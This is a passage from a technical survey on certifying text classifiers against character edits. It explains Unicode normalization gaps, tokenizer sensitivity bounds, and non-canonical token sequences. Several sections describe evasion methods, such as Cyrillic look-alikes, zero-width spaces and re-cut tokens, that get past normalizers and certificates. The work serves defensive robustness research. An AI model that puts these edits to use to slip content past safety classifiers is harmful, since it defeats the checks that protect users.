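Salman and colleagues also trained their own models on altered messages. The resulting robustness carried over almost completely to new changes of the same class, but much less to other kinds, such as look-alike letters. They took the training messages from the test set, which may have inflated the scores on familiar attacks. They had more success with a group of different models that flags a message if any member does, but this raised more false alarms.

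In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hide sequences of invisible characters in documents so that the owner can later test whether someone trained a large language model on those documents. The sequences survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, and ten tokenizers recognized them reliably.

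After fine-tuning, the models reproduced the hidden sequences often enough for the test to reach a true positive rate of 96.7% with no false positives. Li and colleagues chose their 121 characters for this purpose, so other invisible characters may be easier to remove. But developers can't assume that ordinary data cleaning has removed every invisible character.

### NFC and NFKC

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two encodings of é, represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and links the ligature ﬁ with the letters f and i, and the superscript ⁵ with the digit 5, although these look different and the difference sometimes matters.

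Normalization Form C (NFC) merges only canonical equivalents. It splits every character that has a canonical decomposition, sorts each run of combining marks into a fixed order, and then recombines letters with their marks wherever Unicode has a suitable composite character. For example, if Ḋ (D with a dot above) is followed by a combining dot below, NFC splits the sequence into D and two dots, puts the lower dot first, and recombines D with the lower dot, which gives Ḍ followed by a combining dot above. A D followed by the two dots in either order gives the same result. NFC also replaces a few duplicate characters, such as the ohm sign, which becomes the Greek letter omega.

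NFKC follows the same steps but also applies compatibility decompositions. It turns the ligature ﬁ into two letters, full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones, and the single character Ⅳ into the letters IV. This loses information. For example, "2⁵" becomes "25", and a film rating of 4¼ becomes 41⁄4. The Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

NFC and NFKC do not undo the look-alike or the invisible edit, because the Cyrillic а and the zero-width space have no canonical or compatibility decomposition. A test on ordinary English may not reveal this gap, because all the normalization forms leave plain ASCII text unchanged.

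### NFKC_Casefold and skeletons

A stronger rule, NFKC_Casefold, extends NFKC by folding upper and lower case together and removing "default-ignorable" characters, a class that covers many invisible ones. The zero-width space is in this class, according to UnicodeFYI's *default ignorable*, so NFKC_Casefold undoes the invisible edit, but it leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged.

Removing invisible characters can change the meaning of a text. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which a string means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. NFKC_Casefold removes the non-joiner, so a classifier applied afterward receives the same input for both. This matters little in a system that handles only English.

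The order of the operations also matters. Teaching material from Aoyama Gakuin University describes a real service that normalized user names incompletely. A name in small raised capitals became ordinary capitals on the first pass and lower-case letters only on the second, so an attacker could take over another user's account. A classifier's normalizer has the same fault if it lower-cases text before applying NFKC. "ᴳᴿᴱᴬᵀ" then reaches the tokenizer as "GREAT" instead of "great".

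Look-alike letters need a different tool, which the Consortium calls a skeleton. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the document that contains the "scope" example, defines it for comparing identifiers such as user names and web addresses. A program computes the skeleton of a string as follows:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
2. Split accented characters into letters and marks.
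3. Remove default-ignorable characters.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype from a published table.
5. Split accented characters again.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The prototype of the Cyrillic а is the Latin a, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the skeleton.

But the table also merges characters that distinguish English words. It replaces the digit 1 with the letter l, and the letter m with the pair rn. The words "modem" and "modern" therefore have the same skeleton, and a classifier with this normalizer would receive "film" as "filrn". A classifier trained on skeletons would learn such spellings, but it still couldn't distinguish "modem" from "modern". The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons should not be used to normalize identifiers, let alone prose.

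Combining the skeleton table with NFKC also has pitfalls, because the two map some characters differently. The blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, reports 31 such conflicts among the table's roughly 6,565 characters. For example, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into s, while the table turns it into f.

The next table lists which changes each rule undoes, in the sense that the altered text and the ordinary text give the same result.

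| Change | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as a plain e and a combining accent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ligature ﬁ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero-width space | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cyrillic а | no | no | no | yes |
| Word stored backwards between direction controls | no | no | no | yes |
| Extra letter and backspace | no | no | no | no |

NFKC_Casefold removes the direction controls but leaves the letters reversed, so the classifier receives "taerg". The skeleton handles this case only if the program carries out the first step, reordering the characters. The standard lets a program skip that step when a string contains no right-to-left letters. Taken literally, this exception covers a Latin word between two direction controls, so the word stays reversed.

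None of these rules affects the typo, the split or the synonym edit, because those use ordinary letters and spaces. The re-cut happens after normalization, so no normalizer can undo it.

A system can also reject suspicious text instead of rewriting it. This removes strings from R, the set of permitted inputs, which makes the coverage condition easier to meet. Technical Standard 39 includes a suitable test, which checks whether all the characters in a string share a script. In "great" with a Cyrillic а, four letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic, so they share no script and the system can reject the word. However, the test accepts the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" and rejects harmless names such as "Toys-Я-Us". If applied to whole messages, it would also reject any that mix English and Russian.

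### When normalization enlarges an edit

A normalizer can turn a small change in the raw string into a large change in its output. The extreme case is U+FDFA, a single character that represents a whole Arabic phrase. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, NFKC expands it from one code point to 18, and from three UTF-8 bytes to 33. Three of the 18 code points are spaces, so one character becomes four words.

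Suppose a certificate covers ten code-point edits, counted after NFKC. Inserting this one character into the raw string causes 18 insertions after normalization, more than the certificate covers. To cover k insertions of the character, the radius after normalization must be at least 18k code points or 33k bytes. The 128-byte radius that Huang and colleagues reached for malware would cover three insertions. NFC expands text less, by at most a factor of three.

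An edit can also affect the characters around it. If someone inserts a combining dot below after Ḋ, NFC produces Ḍ followed by a combining dot above, as described earlier, so one inserted code point becomes a substitution plus an insertion.

A deletion can have a much larger effect. If a letter with n accents above it is followed by a letter with n marks below it, deleting the second letter attaches its marks to the first, and normalization then sorts the lower marks in front of the upper ones. This single deletion changes the normalized text by about 2n edits. So no fixed factor converts a radius on raw strings into a radius on normalized strings, unless the system limits how many marks can follow a letter. The Unicode Consortium has a format that does this by inserting a separator to break up any run of more than 30 marks. A classifier could also reject such runs, since no ordinary text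 contains them.

Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. The word "cafe" and a combining acute accent are each in NFC, but joined together they are not, because NFC requires the e and the accent to be a single é. The same can happen with each of Unicode's four normalization forms. Cutting a normalized string, however, always leaves normalized pieces.

A system that normalizes a user's text and then inserts it into a template can therefore give the tokenizer a string that N would never produce, so a proof about N(R) does not cover it. Normalizing the complete text after joining avoids the problem. So does starting the second piece with a character that cannot combine with the text before it, such as an ordinary letter.

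### The same certificate with another normalizer

A proof that T(N₁(R)) lies inside C applies to a system that uses the normalizer N₁. If the deployed system uses a different normalizer, N₂, the guarantee holds only if T(N₂(R)) also lies inside C. That follows if N₁ and N₂ give the same output for every string in R. Otherwise, it must be checked.

Widely used tokenizers normalize text differently. Google's original code for BERT deletes the zero-width space in a cleaning step. SentencePiece, the tokenizer library behind T5, applies NFKC by default and also turns the zero-width space into an ordinary space. GPT-2's tokenizer has no normalizer. The following table shows the text that each tokenizer splits into subwords, after any cleaning or normalization.

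| Input | BERT (lower-case version) | SentencePiece default | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "café" | cafe | café | café |
| "film" with the ligature ﬁ | unchanged | film | unchanged |
| "great" with a zero-width space | great | gre at | unchanged |
| "great" with a Cyrillic а | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

BERT's cleaning step removes the invisible character, so any certificate for the original sentence also covers the edited one. SentencePiece's default rule replaces the same character with a space, which splits the word in two. A certificate that allows only word substitutions doesn't cover the result, because the sentence now has an extra word. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the invisible character.

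The certification script and the live service may clean text differently because they use different programming languages and libraries. For example, the script might apply NFKC_Casefold while the service applies only NFKC. The two give identical results on ordinary lower-case English, but only NFKC_Casefold removes zero-width spaces. The certified accuracy may then be correct for the script's pipeline but wrong for the service.

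Two implementations of the same normalization rule can give different results if they follow different versions of Unicode, but this risk is small for NFC and NFKC. Since version 4.1, the Consortium has guaranteed that a string normalizes to the same result in every version that contains all its characters. An older library leaves newer characters unchanged, whereas a newer one may decompose or reorder them. The Consortium also defines a strict procedure in which a library stops with an error at any character missing from its version of Unicode. A certified system that used this procedure would reject such strings instead of passing on unchecked text.

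Skeletons have no comparable guarantee. The Unicode Consortium reserves the right to change the confusables table and tells users to recompute stored skeletons after each update. A single program can also mix Unicode versions. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable* describes a Ruby skeleton library that uses the confusables table from Unicode 17, while its normalization depends on the user's version of Ruby. The library also lacks the step that puts characters in display order, so it would miss the reversed word in the table of normalization rules. A developer who certifies a classifier with the full standard but deploys it with this library is using two different normalizers, although both are called "skeleton".

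Unicode has also changed which characters count as spaces. An old data file in the source code of Chromium, the open-source browser, lists U+180E, the Mongolian vowel separator, as white space, but Unicode removed the character from that class in 2013. A pre-tokenizer using the old list splits a word at this character, while one using the current list does not, even if the network, merge rules and proof are identical. The Chromium file also lists only seven of Unicode's twelve current direction controls, so a cleaning step based on it would leave the other five in the text.

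## How one character edit changes a subword token sequence

The normalization rules above leave the typo unchanged, so the tokenizer receives "the film was grwat". Of the toy tokenizer's four merge rules, (e,a), (g,r), (ea,t) and (gr,eat), only (g,r) applies, because the other three need the missing "e". The tokenizer therefore outputs "gr", "w", "a" and "t" instead of the single token "great". This change amounts to four token edits, since "gr" replaces "great" and "w", "a" and "t" are inserted.

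Other edits to the same word cost more or less than this.

| Character edit | Tokens afterwards | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Add s: "greats" | great, s | 1 |
| Delete g: "reat" | r, eat | 2 |
| Delete e: "grat" | gr, a, t | 3 |
| Replace e: "grwat" | gr, w, a, t | 4 |
| Insert w: "grewat" | gr, e, w, a, t | 5 |

The last edit changes the token sequence the most because it separates the e from the a. This blocks the first merge and the two later merges that need "ea" or "eat".

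An edit that adds only one token can fall outside a certificate that compares sequences position by position. If someone types "fillm" instead of "film", the toy tokenizer has no merges for the word, so the sentence grows from eleven tokens to twelve and the token Levenshtein distance is 1. The tokens m, w, a, s and "great" all move one place to the right. If the software pads both sequences to the same length, they differ in six positions. Interval bounds, which need a fixed number of positions, don't cover this typo. A certificate stated in token Levenshtein distance can count it as one edit, but whether that helps depends on how many token edits a single typed character can cause.

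### How far a change spreads

BPE applies its merge rules in ranked order wherever they fit, not from left to right, so a new character could in principle affect tokens far away. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that appending text changes at most as many of the old tokens as there are merge rules, provided the merge list is "proper", meaning that earlier rules build the pieces that later rules need. In the proof, the first rule can join the new text to the last old token, the second can reach one token further back, and so on.

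Some lists reach this limit. With the four rules (a,t), (e,at), (r,eat) and (g,reat), the string "grea" stays split into four letters because no rule applies. Adding a t at the end triggers all four rules in turn and replaces those four tokens with the single token "great".

Because this lookahead is finite, a program can tokenize a stream of text while holding only a limited amount of it in memory. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates from GPT-2's merge list that appended text can affect only the last 129 bytes before it. The theorem alone would allow a much longer reach because GPT-2 has 50,000 merge rules, and an earlier general formula gives a limit of 167,515 bytes.

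Text added on the left can change every token. In an example from Berglund and van der Merwe, the merge rules (c,ab), (ab,c) and (a,b), in that order, split "abcabcabc" into abc, abc, abc. Adding a c in front changes the result to cab, cab, cab, c, and the same happens with longer strings of this form, whatever their length. This list isn't proper, because (c,ab) ranks above the rule that builds "ab". Some proper lists also allow unlimited effects, and Berglund and van der Merwe asked whether an easily checked property identifies them.

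Nidhögg separates two measures of how an edit changes tokenization: how far along the string the token boundaries move, and the label distance, which is the Levenshtein distance between the token sequences before and after the edit. For example, if the tokenizer's only rule joins two hyphens, a row of six hyphens becomes three double hyphens. Adding a seventh at the front gives three double hyphens followed by a single one. Every old boundary has moved relative to the characters, but the token sequence has only gained one token at the end, so the label distance is 1. A Levenshtein certificate depends only on the label distance.

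There is often no limit to how far the boundary changes extend. This was true for 370 of the 484 small proper lists that Nidhögg checked, although Berglund and van der Merwe's random tests had suggested that the effect is often finite. In lists that satisfy the ordering condition described below, the cause is always a rule that joins two copies of the same token, provided that two copies occur side by side when the tokenizer reaches that rule. GPT-2's list has 244 such rules.

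### A constant for every text

A certificate needs a number C such that one character edit, anywhere in any text, never causes more than C token edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have called for such constants, known as Lipschitz constants, for tokenizers. Some merge lists have no such constant. In the "abc" example, one character edit replaces n tokens with n different ones and adds a c, which makes n + 1 token edits, and n can be arbitrarily large.

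Nidhögg proves that a constant exists if every rule that produces a token ranks above every rule that uses it. Being proper is not enough, because a proper list may contain a second, later rule that produces the same token. Nidhögg gives a proper list of six rules with such a duplicate, where adding a single b in front of "aabbaabb…" changes every token. GPT-2's list satisfies this ordering condition.

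Under this condition, BPE amounts to one pass through the text per rule, in ranked order. Each pass can turn one difference between two token sequences into several. A substitution becomes at most a substitution plus an insertion or deletion. An insertion or deletion becomes at most one substitution plus two insertions or deletions. If s and t are the largest distances that r passes can produce from one substitution and from one insertion or deletion, respectively, then r + 1 passes can produce at most

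s′ = s + t and t′ = s + 2t.

Both start at 1, so the pairs are (1, 1), (2, 3), (5, 8), (13, 21), and so on. These are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. With m merge rules, substituting a character causes at most F(2m+1) token edits, and inserting or deleting one causes at most F(2m+2), where F(1) = F(2) = 1. For one rule the second bound is 3, and the hyphen rule reaches it. With this rule, "---" becomes the tokens "--" and "-". Inserting an x after the first hyphen gives "-", "x" and "--", which is three token edits away.

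For longer lists the Fibonacci bound is far too high, because it assumes that every difference multiplies in every pass. Nidhögg's second bound groups the differences into clusters, separated by stretches where the two sequences agree. At the start there is one cluster of size 1. Each pass creates at most one new cluster, and if there are c clusters, it adds at most c + 1 to their total size. After m passes the total is at most

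1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1) = (m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

Some ordered lists come within a constant factor of this formula, so no formula that covers all ordered lists can be much lower. A simple family of lists joins hyphens into twos, then fours, then eights, and reaches 2m + 1 edits. With two rules, a row of eleven hyphens becomes tokens of length 4, 4, 2 and 1. Typing an x after the third hyphen gives 2, 1, x, 4, 4, which is five edits away. More elaborate lists of seven or more rules reach (m² + 11m + 20)/10 edits, rounded down. The worst case therefore grows with the square of the number of rules, between m²/10 and m²/2 for long lists.

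| Merge rules | Fibonacci bound | Quadratic bound | Distance that some list reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 55 | 15 | 9 |
| 50,000 | a number with about 20,900 digits | 1.25 billion | 250 million |

With tens of thousands of merges, these constants are too large to be useful. If two texts have 300 tokens each, their token distance cannot exceed 300, so a bound of 1.25 billion adds nothing. A sharper quadratic bound relies on the fact that only rules joining two identical tokens can create new clusters. GPT-2 has 244 such rules, which lowers the bound to about 12 million, still more than the number of tokens in any text that a classifier is likely to read.

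GPT-2's true constant may be much smaller, since the lists that reach the high values were designed to do so. Nidhögg gives a procedure for computing the exact constant of a given list, but the computation grows exponentially with the constant and with the length of the longest token, and the preprint reports exact values only for small lists. Usable bounds exist for short lists. For a list of m rules, none of which joins two identical tokens, Nidhögg proves a limit of 1 + 3m/2, with the fraction rounded up. The toy list meets this condition and has four rules, so one character edit in any text causes at most seven token edits.

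### Words as barriers

These constants describe the merge list alone. In a real tokenizer, merges never cross from one of the pre-tokenizer's pieces to the next, so an edit inside a word can change only that word's tokens. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is at most the length of the longer one, and a word of L characters has at most L tokens if the smallest tokens are characters. So if a system splits text at spaces, discards the spaces, and rejects any text with a word of more than 20 characters, C is at most 20, whatever the merge list. If the smallest tokens are bytes, the limit is 80, because a character can take four bytes, but this is still far below 12 million.

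Edits that add or remove a space change the pieces themselves. The split edit turns "great" into "gre at", which the toy tokenizer encodes as gr, e, a, t. That takes four token edits, the same as "grwat". Removing the space from "was great" changes no tokens, because the toy tokenizer discards spaces and no rule joins s and g. Removing it from "sea trip" takes two token edits, because the rule (ea,t) now applies across the old gap and merges "ea" and "t" into "eat". GPT-2's pre-tokenizer attaches each space to the word after it, so "great" with a space in front and "great" without one are different strings. In all these cases, the change stops at the outer edges of the words that the edit splits or joins.

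The barrier fails when pieces are long. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and that programmers often strip unnecessary spaces from code to make files smaller. Web addresses also produce long pieces.

Many tokenizers also use a more complicated rule than splitting at spaces. Dalirrooyfard and Ye (2026), in *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, describe the usual rule, in which a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text) defines the pieces and the program repeatedly takes the longest match. Suppose the pattern matches any run of a's that ends in b, and otherwise any single letter. Then "aaaa" is split into four pieces, but "aaaab" is a single piece. The same happens with a run of any length, so adding one character can change every piece. The finite lookahead of BPE therefore does not carry over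 to the whole pipeline.

Dalirrooyfard and Ye also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that works for every pattern and merge list can process text as it arrives and output each token as soon as later text can no longer change it. This is a worst-case result about arbitrary patterns. When text is split only at spaces, the argument about word length is enough.

### WordPiece and Unigram

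WordPiece has no merge rules, so Nidhögg's constants don't apply to it. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) illustrates WordPiece's longest-match rule with the vocabulary a, b, n, s, ba, na, ban, bana. The rule splits "bananas" into bana, na, s. Deleting the b gives a, na, na, s, which differs from the original sequence by two token edits.

WordPiece chooses each token by looking only at the next few characters, up to the length of the longest piece in the vocabulary, so text added at the end can change only the last few tokens. Text added at the front can change every token. With the vocabulary a, b, ab, ba, the string "ababab" becomes ab, ab, ab. Adding a b at the front produces ba, ba, ba, b, which is four token edits away, and this number grows with the length of the string. BPE with the rules (a,b) and (b,a) has the same four tokens but produces b,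 ab, ab, ab, which is only one edit away. So unless words have a maximum length, WordPiece can have no constant bound on the number of token edits caused by one character edit, even where BPE has a small one.

If "great" is a single token, replacing it with BERT's fallback, the unknown token, takes only one token edit, even though the classifier then receives no information about the word.

Cognetta and Okazaki show that a finite-state transducer, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads characters and writes tokens, can implement BPE and WordPiece. Given a pattern that describes a set of strings, their method builds a second machine that accepts exactly the canonical token sequences of those strings. They developed it to make language models produce text in a required format, but a pattern can also describe all strings within k edits of a given text. The method could therefore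 represent every token sequence that up to k typos can produce, without listing the misspelled strings.

Unigram, the third common method, assigns a probability to every piece in the vocabulary and chooses the split with the highest product. Berglund and van der Merwe leave it out of their analysis, and Nidhögg's results concern merge lists only. Under Unigram, the changes from one edit can spread through a whole word. If each piece's score is the negative logarithm of its probability, the chosen split is the one with the lowest total score. Suppose a and b score 5 each, ab scores 3 and ba scores 2.9. Ten copies of "ab" in a row score 30 as ten ab tokens, and the next best split scores 36.1. With a b added in front, a b followed by ten ab tokens scores 35, but ten ba tokens followed by a b score 34. Adding one letter therefore changes all ten tokens and adds an eleventh. The word-length limit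 still applies to Unigram if none of its pieces crosses a space.

### What happens to ordinary text

Random errors change the token sequence much less on average than these worst cases do. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the average change for five tokenizers. In one test they replaced each character with a random one with a probability of 10%, and in another they deleted each word with the same probability. They divided the token Levenshtein distance by the number of tokens in the unaltered text.

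| Tokenizer | Character noise | Word deletion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM and BGE) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.86 | 0.09 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.71 | 0.11 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.69 | 0.11 | 6.6 |

Tao and colleagues attribute the gap to retokenization. A wrong character can split one token into several, while deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged. But character noise also affects more words. When noise changes a tenth of the characters, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the noise alters 41% of such words, about four times as many as word deletion removes. Dividing the ratios in the table by 4.1 leaves a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 per affected word. For words of this length, the number of affected words explains most of the gap, and retokenization roughly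 doubles the gap.

The paper's own per-edit figures support this. One character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and one word deletion changes 1.0 to 1.7, so the ratio is about two or three, not six to ten.

The ratio also falls towards 4 at higher noise rates, as the counting argument predicts. At 50%, the highest rate in the study, character noise would alter 97% of five-letter words, only about twice the share that word deletion removes. Tao and colleagues also tested concentrating character noise in contiguous blocks while keeping its rate fixed. The token distance fell from 0.73 for single characters to 0.36 for blocks of twelve, because the same number of wrong characters affected fewer words.

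A proof cannot use the average of three tokens per edit as C, because an attacker can choose the edit that changes the most tokens. Token distance is also an imperfect measure of harm, since at equal token distance, word edits moved the models' internal representation of a text about three times as far as character edits did. A Levenshtein certificate treats both kinds of edit the same, so it must allow for the more harmful kind.

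A model that reads single characters avoids the problem because each character edit changes exactly one token. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, which reads characters, and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55% of theirs.

### Converting a token radius into a character radius

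Suppose a certificate covers every token sequence within Levenshtein distance r of the original one, and each character edit causes at most C token edits. An attacker who makes k character edits passes through a chain of strings, each one edit from the last. Each step changes the token sequence by at most C edits, so the total is at most kC. The certificate covers the result if kC ≤ r. The character radius is therefore at least

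r/C, rounded down.

With r = 6 and C = 4, the character radius is 6/4 = 1.5, rounded down to 1. Two character edits could cause eight token edits, more than the six the certificate covers. For the film sentence, C = 4 is correct if attackers can only replace characters. If they can also insert them, C is 5, as with "grewat", and the character radius is still 1.

A bound computed for a single text can give a certificate where a bound for all texts gives none. For the toy tokenizer, the bound for all texts is seven token edits per character edit, so a token radius of 6 certifies 6/7 of a character edit, which rounds down to zero. For one particular input, a program can list every neighbour instead. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, 981 strings lie one edit away from the 18-character film sentence. None needs more than five token edits, and the 24 that need five insert a letter other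 than e or a between the e and the a of "great". A token radius of 6 therefore covers any one-character edit to this sentence. The program doesn't have to retokenize each neighbour in full. Berglund and van der Merwe give an algorithm that starts at the edit and works outwards until the old and new tokens agree, and with a pre-tokenizer, it is enough to retokenize the affected words.

A constant found in this way is valid only for the first edit, because the second edit starts from a different string. Suppose the merge rules are (u,n), (un,t), (unt,i) and (unti,l). The string "til" is three tokens, and any single character edit changes its token sequence by at most one token edit. But inserting u and n in front of it produces "until", a single token that is three token edits away from the original sequence. Using C = 1 with a token radius of 2 would therefore give a character radius of 2,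 which is false. For two edits, the program must list the strings two edits away or use a constant that also holds for all the neighbours.

Checking every string within several character edits can give a larger character radius than dividing the token radius by the most token edits one character edit can cause, because the token changes from edits to the same word overlap. In the film sentence, one character edit causes at most five token edits, and two cause at most seven. With a token radius of 7, dividing by 5 gives a character radius of 1, while checking the roughly half a million strings within two edits gives 2.

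Such lists soon become too long for whole reviews, but if the spaces stay fixed, each word can be treated separately. For each word, the program finds the largest token distance that one edit, two edits, and so on can cause. It then distributes k edits over the words so that the sum of these distances is as large as possible. This sum is an upper limit on the token distance for the whole review, and the program doesn't have to list every combination of misspelled words to find it.

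For a single edit, one can also classify every neighbour, but tokenizing a string takes much less computation than running a large network on it.

The conversion also works for certificates in other units. The next table shows how many character edits a certified radius of 6 in each unit is guaranteed to cover.

| Unit of the certificate | Largest cost of one character edit | Guaranteed character radius |
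|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 6 |
| Words separated by spaces | 2 | 3 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 4 | 1 |
| Toy tokens, film sentence only | 5 | 1 |
| Toy tokens, any text | at most 7 | 0 |
| Subword tokens, words of up to 20 characters | at most 20 | 0 |
| GPT-2's merges without a pre-tokenizer | at most about 12 million | 0 |

One character edit can change a word sequence by up to two word edits, because it can add or remove a space, as the split edit does. Any other typo changes it by one word edit. The same character edit can change a byte sequence by up to four byte edits, because an attacker can replace an English letter with a four-byte character.

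A radius measured in whole words therefore covers more character edits than the same radius measured in subword tokens. But a radius of six words is harder to achieve, because the classifier has to withstand six arbitrary words anywhere in the text. Huang and colleagues report a median radius of two words for AG-News, which guarantees robustness to one character edit, or two if the attacker cannot add or remove spaces.

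## One string, several token sequences

The conversions from token edits to character edits assume that the tokenizer always turns a given string into the same token sequence. The re-cut, the last of the six example edits, violates this assumption. The string is still "the film was great", but the model receives the tokens "gr" and "eat" instead of "great". A token sequence is non-canonical if it spells a string but differs from the sequence the tokenizer's algorithm produces for that string.

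### Counting the segmentations

The toy tokenizer's vocabulary contains each individual character and the four pieces its merge rules build: "ea", "gr", "eat" and "great". There are seven ways to spell "great" with these tokens, one of which is canonical.

| Segmentation | Token edits from the canonical one |
|---|---|
| great (canonical) | 0 |
| gr, eat | 2 |
| g, r, eat | 3 |
| gr, ea, t | 3 |
| gr, e, a, t | 4 |
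| g, r, ea, t | 4 |
| g, r, e, a, t | 5 |

A program can count the segmentations without listing them. Let n(i) be the number of ways to segment the first i letters, with n(0) = 1. The last token of each segmentation starts right after some earlier position j, so

n(i) = Σ n(j), summed over every j < i for which the letters from j + 1 to i form a token.

For "great", the values n(1) to n(5) are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7. The last value counts four segmentations that end in the token "t", two that end in the token "eat", and "great" itself.

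The other words in the film sentence contain none of the longer tokens, so the whole sentence also has seven segmentations. A review containing "great" ten times has at least 7¹⁰ segmentations, or about 282 million. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the vocabulary of Meta's language model Llama 2 and count 52 segmentations of the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract.

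They store all of these in a decision diagram, a graph with one node for each position in the string and one edge for each token that fits between two positions. The diagram for "great" has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and nine edges. For example, "gr" leads from node 0 to node 2, and "eat" leads from node 2 to node 5. Every route from node 0 to node 5 is one segmentation. The diagram stays small because routes share edges. For example, the three ways to continue from node 2 are the same whether the route arrived by "gr" or by "g" and "r". To sample a segmentation uniformly at random, the program chooses an edge at each node in proportion to the number of complete routes that use it. At node 0, those numbers are 3 for "g", 3 for "gr" and 1 for "great".

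### How such sequences reach a model

The most direct way is an interface that accepts token numbers instead of text, because the caller then chooses the segmentation.

Language models also produce non-canonical sequences themselves, because at each step a model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that its tokenizer would never output at that point. The canonical sequence is usually by far the most likely, but in one example from Geh and colleagues, the split "Hyp, no, patu, rist" has 99.5% of the probability for the word "Hypnopaturist", and the canonical "Hyp, nop, atu, rist" has 0.04%.

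In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested whether commercial and open models generate the same text as different token sequences. They asked the models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts and repeated each prompt 100 times. For German, every model except Google's Gemini sometimes returned identical texts with different numbers of tokens. In one case, two identical translations had 26 and 28 tokens. Gemini also produced non-canonical outputs, but under 1% of the time. A classifier that checks a model's output would receive such sequences if it read the generated tokens directly instead of converting them to text first.

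Some developers segment text non-canonically on purpose. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training methods that randomize the segmentation, including BPE-dropout and StochasTok. BPE-dropout skips merge rules at random. If it skips the toy tokenizer's last rule, the result is the re-cut. StochasTok splits randomly chosen tokens in two. If such a method is left on after training, the system will also receive random segmentations in use.

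Other developers may choose a segmentation because it works better. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested Llama 3.1 on sums with ten-digit numbers. The model's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining.

Two BPE programs with the same merge list can also tokenize a string differently if the list is not proper and only one program returns to the top of the list after every merge. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) gives an example with the rules (aa,a) and (a,a), in that order, and the string "aaaa". A program that goes through the list once can't apply the first rule, because no "aa" token exists yet, so it applies the second and outputs aa, aa. A program that returns to the top forms one "aa", then applies the first rule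 and outputs aaa, a.

Reordering the rules often removes such conflicts, but Jiang and Gong report that their reordering method fails for Google's Gemma 3 because of its rules for runs of newline characters. According to Steger and colleagues, the Llama 3 tokenizer skips the merge rules if the whole string is already in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, where merging splits "abcd" into a, bc, d, this shortcut would return the single token "abcd" if the vocabulary contained it.

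Fast parallel tokenizers can miss merges. Kovilur, Shekar and Azad (2026), in *LLBPE*, present a tokenizer for graphics processors with up to 5.2 times the throughput of the best earlier one. It splits text into blocks with a fixed number of bytes, processes them in parallel, and never merges tokens across block boundaries. If a boundary falls after "gre" in "great", the toy rules produce gr, e, a, t. The split edit, "gre at", gives the same tokens, but here the text contains no space.

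Kovilur and colleagues compared their output with the Hugging Face tokenizer's on three novels, using GPT-2's merge list. They measured similarity by dividing the token Levenshtein distance between the two outputs by the number of tokens and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was close to 99% for *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* and 96% for *War and Peace*. Longer blocks gave higher similarity because they leave fewer boundaries.

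For a text of 300 tokens, a similarity of 96% means about 12 token edits. Kovilur and colleagues did not test how these differences affect a model's answers. The position of the boundaries also depends on where the text starts within a block. If a service joined several users' texts before cutting them, the same review could produce different tokens on different occasions.

Changing the vocabulary has a similar effect. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, point out that developers sometimes prune or replace a tokenizer's vocabulary after pretraining. The model then receives text in segmentations it did not see during training, and a certificate proved with the old tokenizer no longer applies.

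### Why a certificate on strings does not help

Let g(s) = f(T(N(s))) be the label that the complete pipeline gives the string s. A certificate on strings guarantees that g(s′) = g(s) for every permitted string s′. Splitting "great" into "gr, eat" changes no characters, so s′ = s and the guarantee reduces to g(s) = g(s), which is true of any classifier. It does not cover the label f would give "gr, eat", because the pipeline never passes that sequence to f.

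Suppose a classifier adds up one score per token and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The token "great" scores 2, "eat" scores −3, and all others score 0, so the film sentence scores 2. If someone adds any one letter to the end, the toy tokenizer still outputs "great" followed by that letter, so the score is still 2 and the prediction is certified for all 26 variants. The re-cut token sequence contains "eat" instead of "great" and scores −3, so the classifier labels the unaltered sentence "negative".

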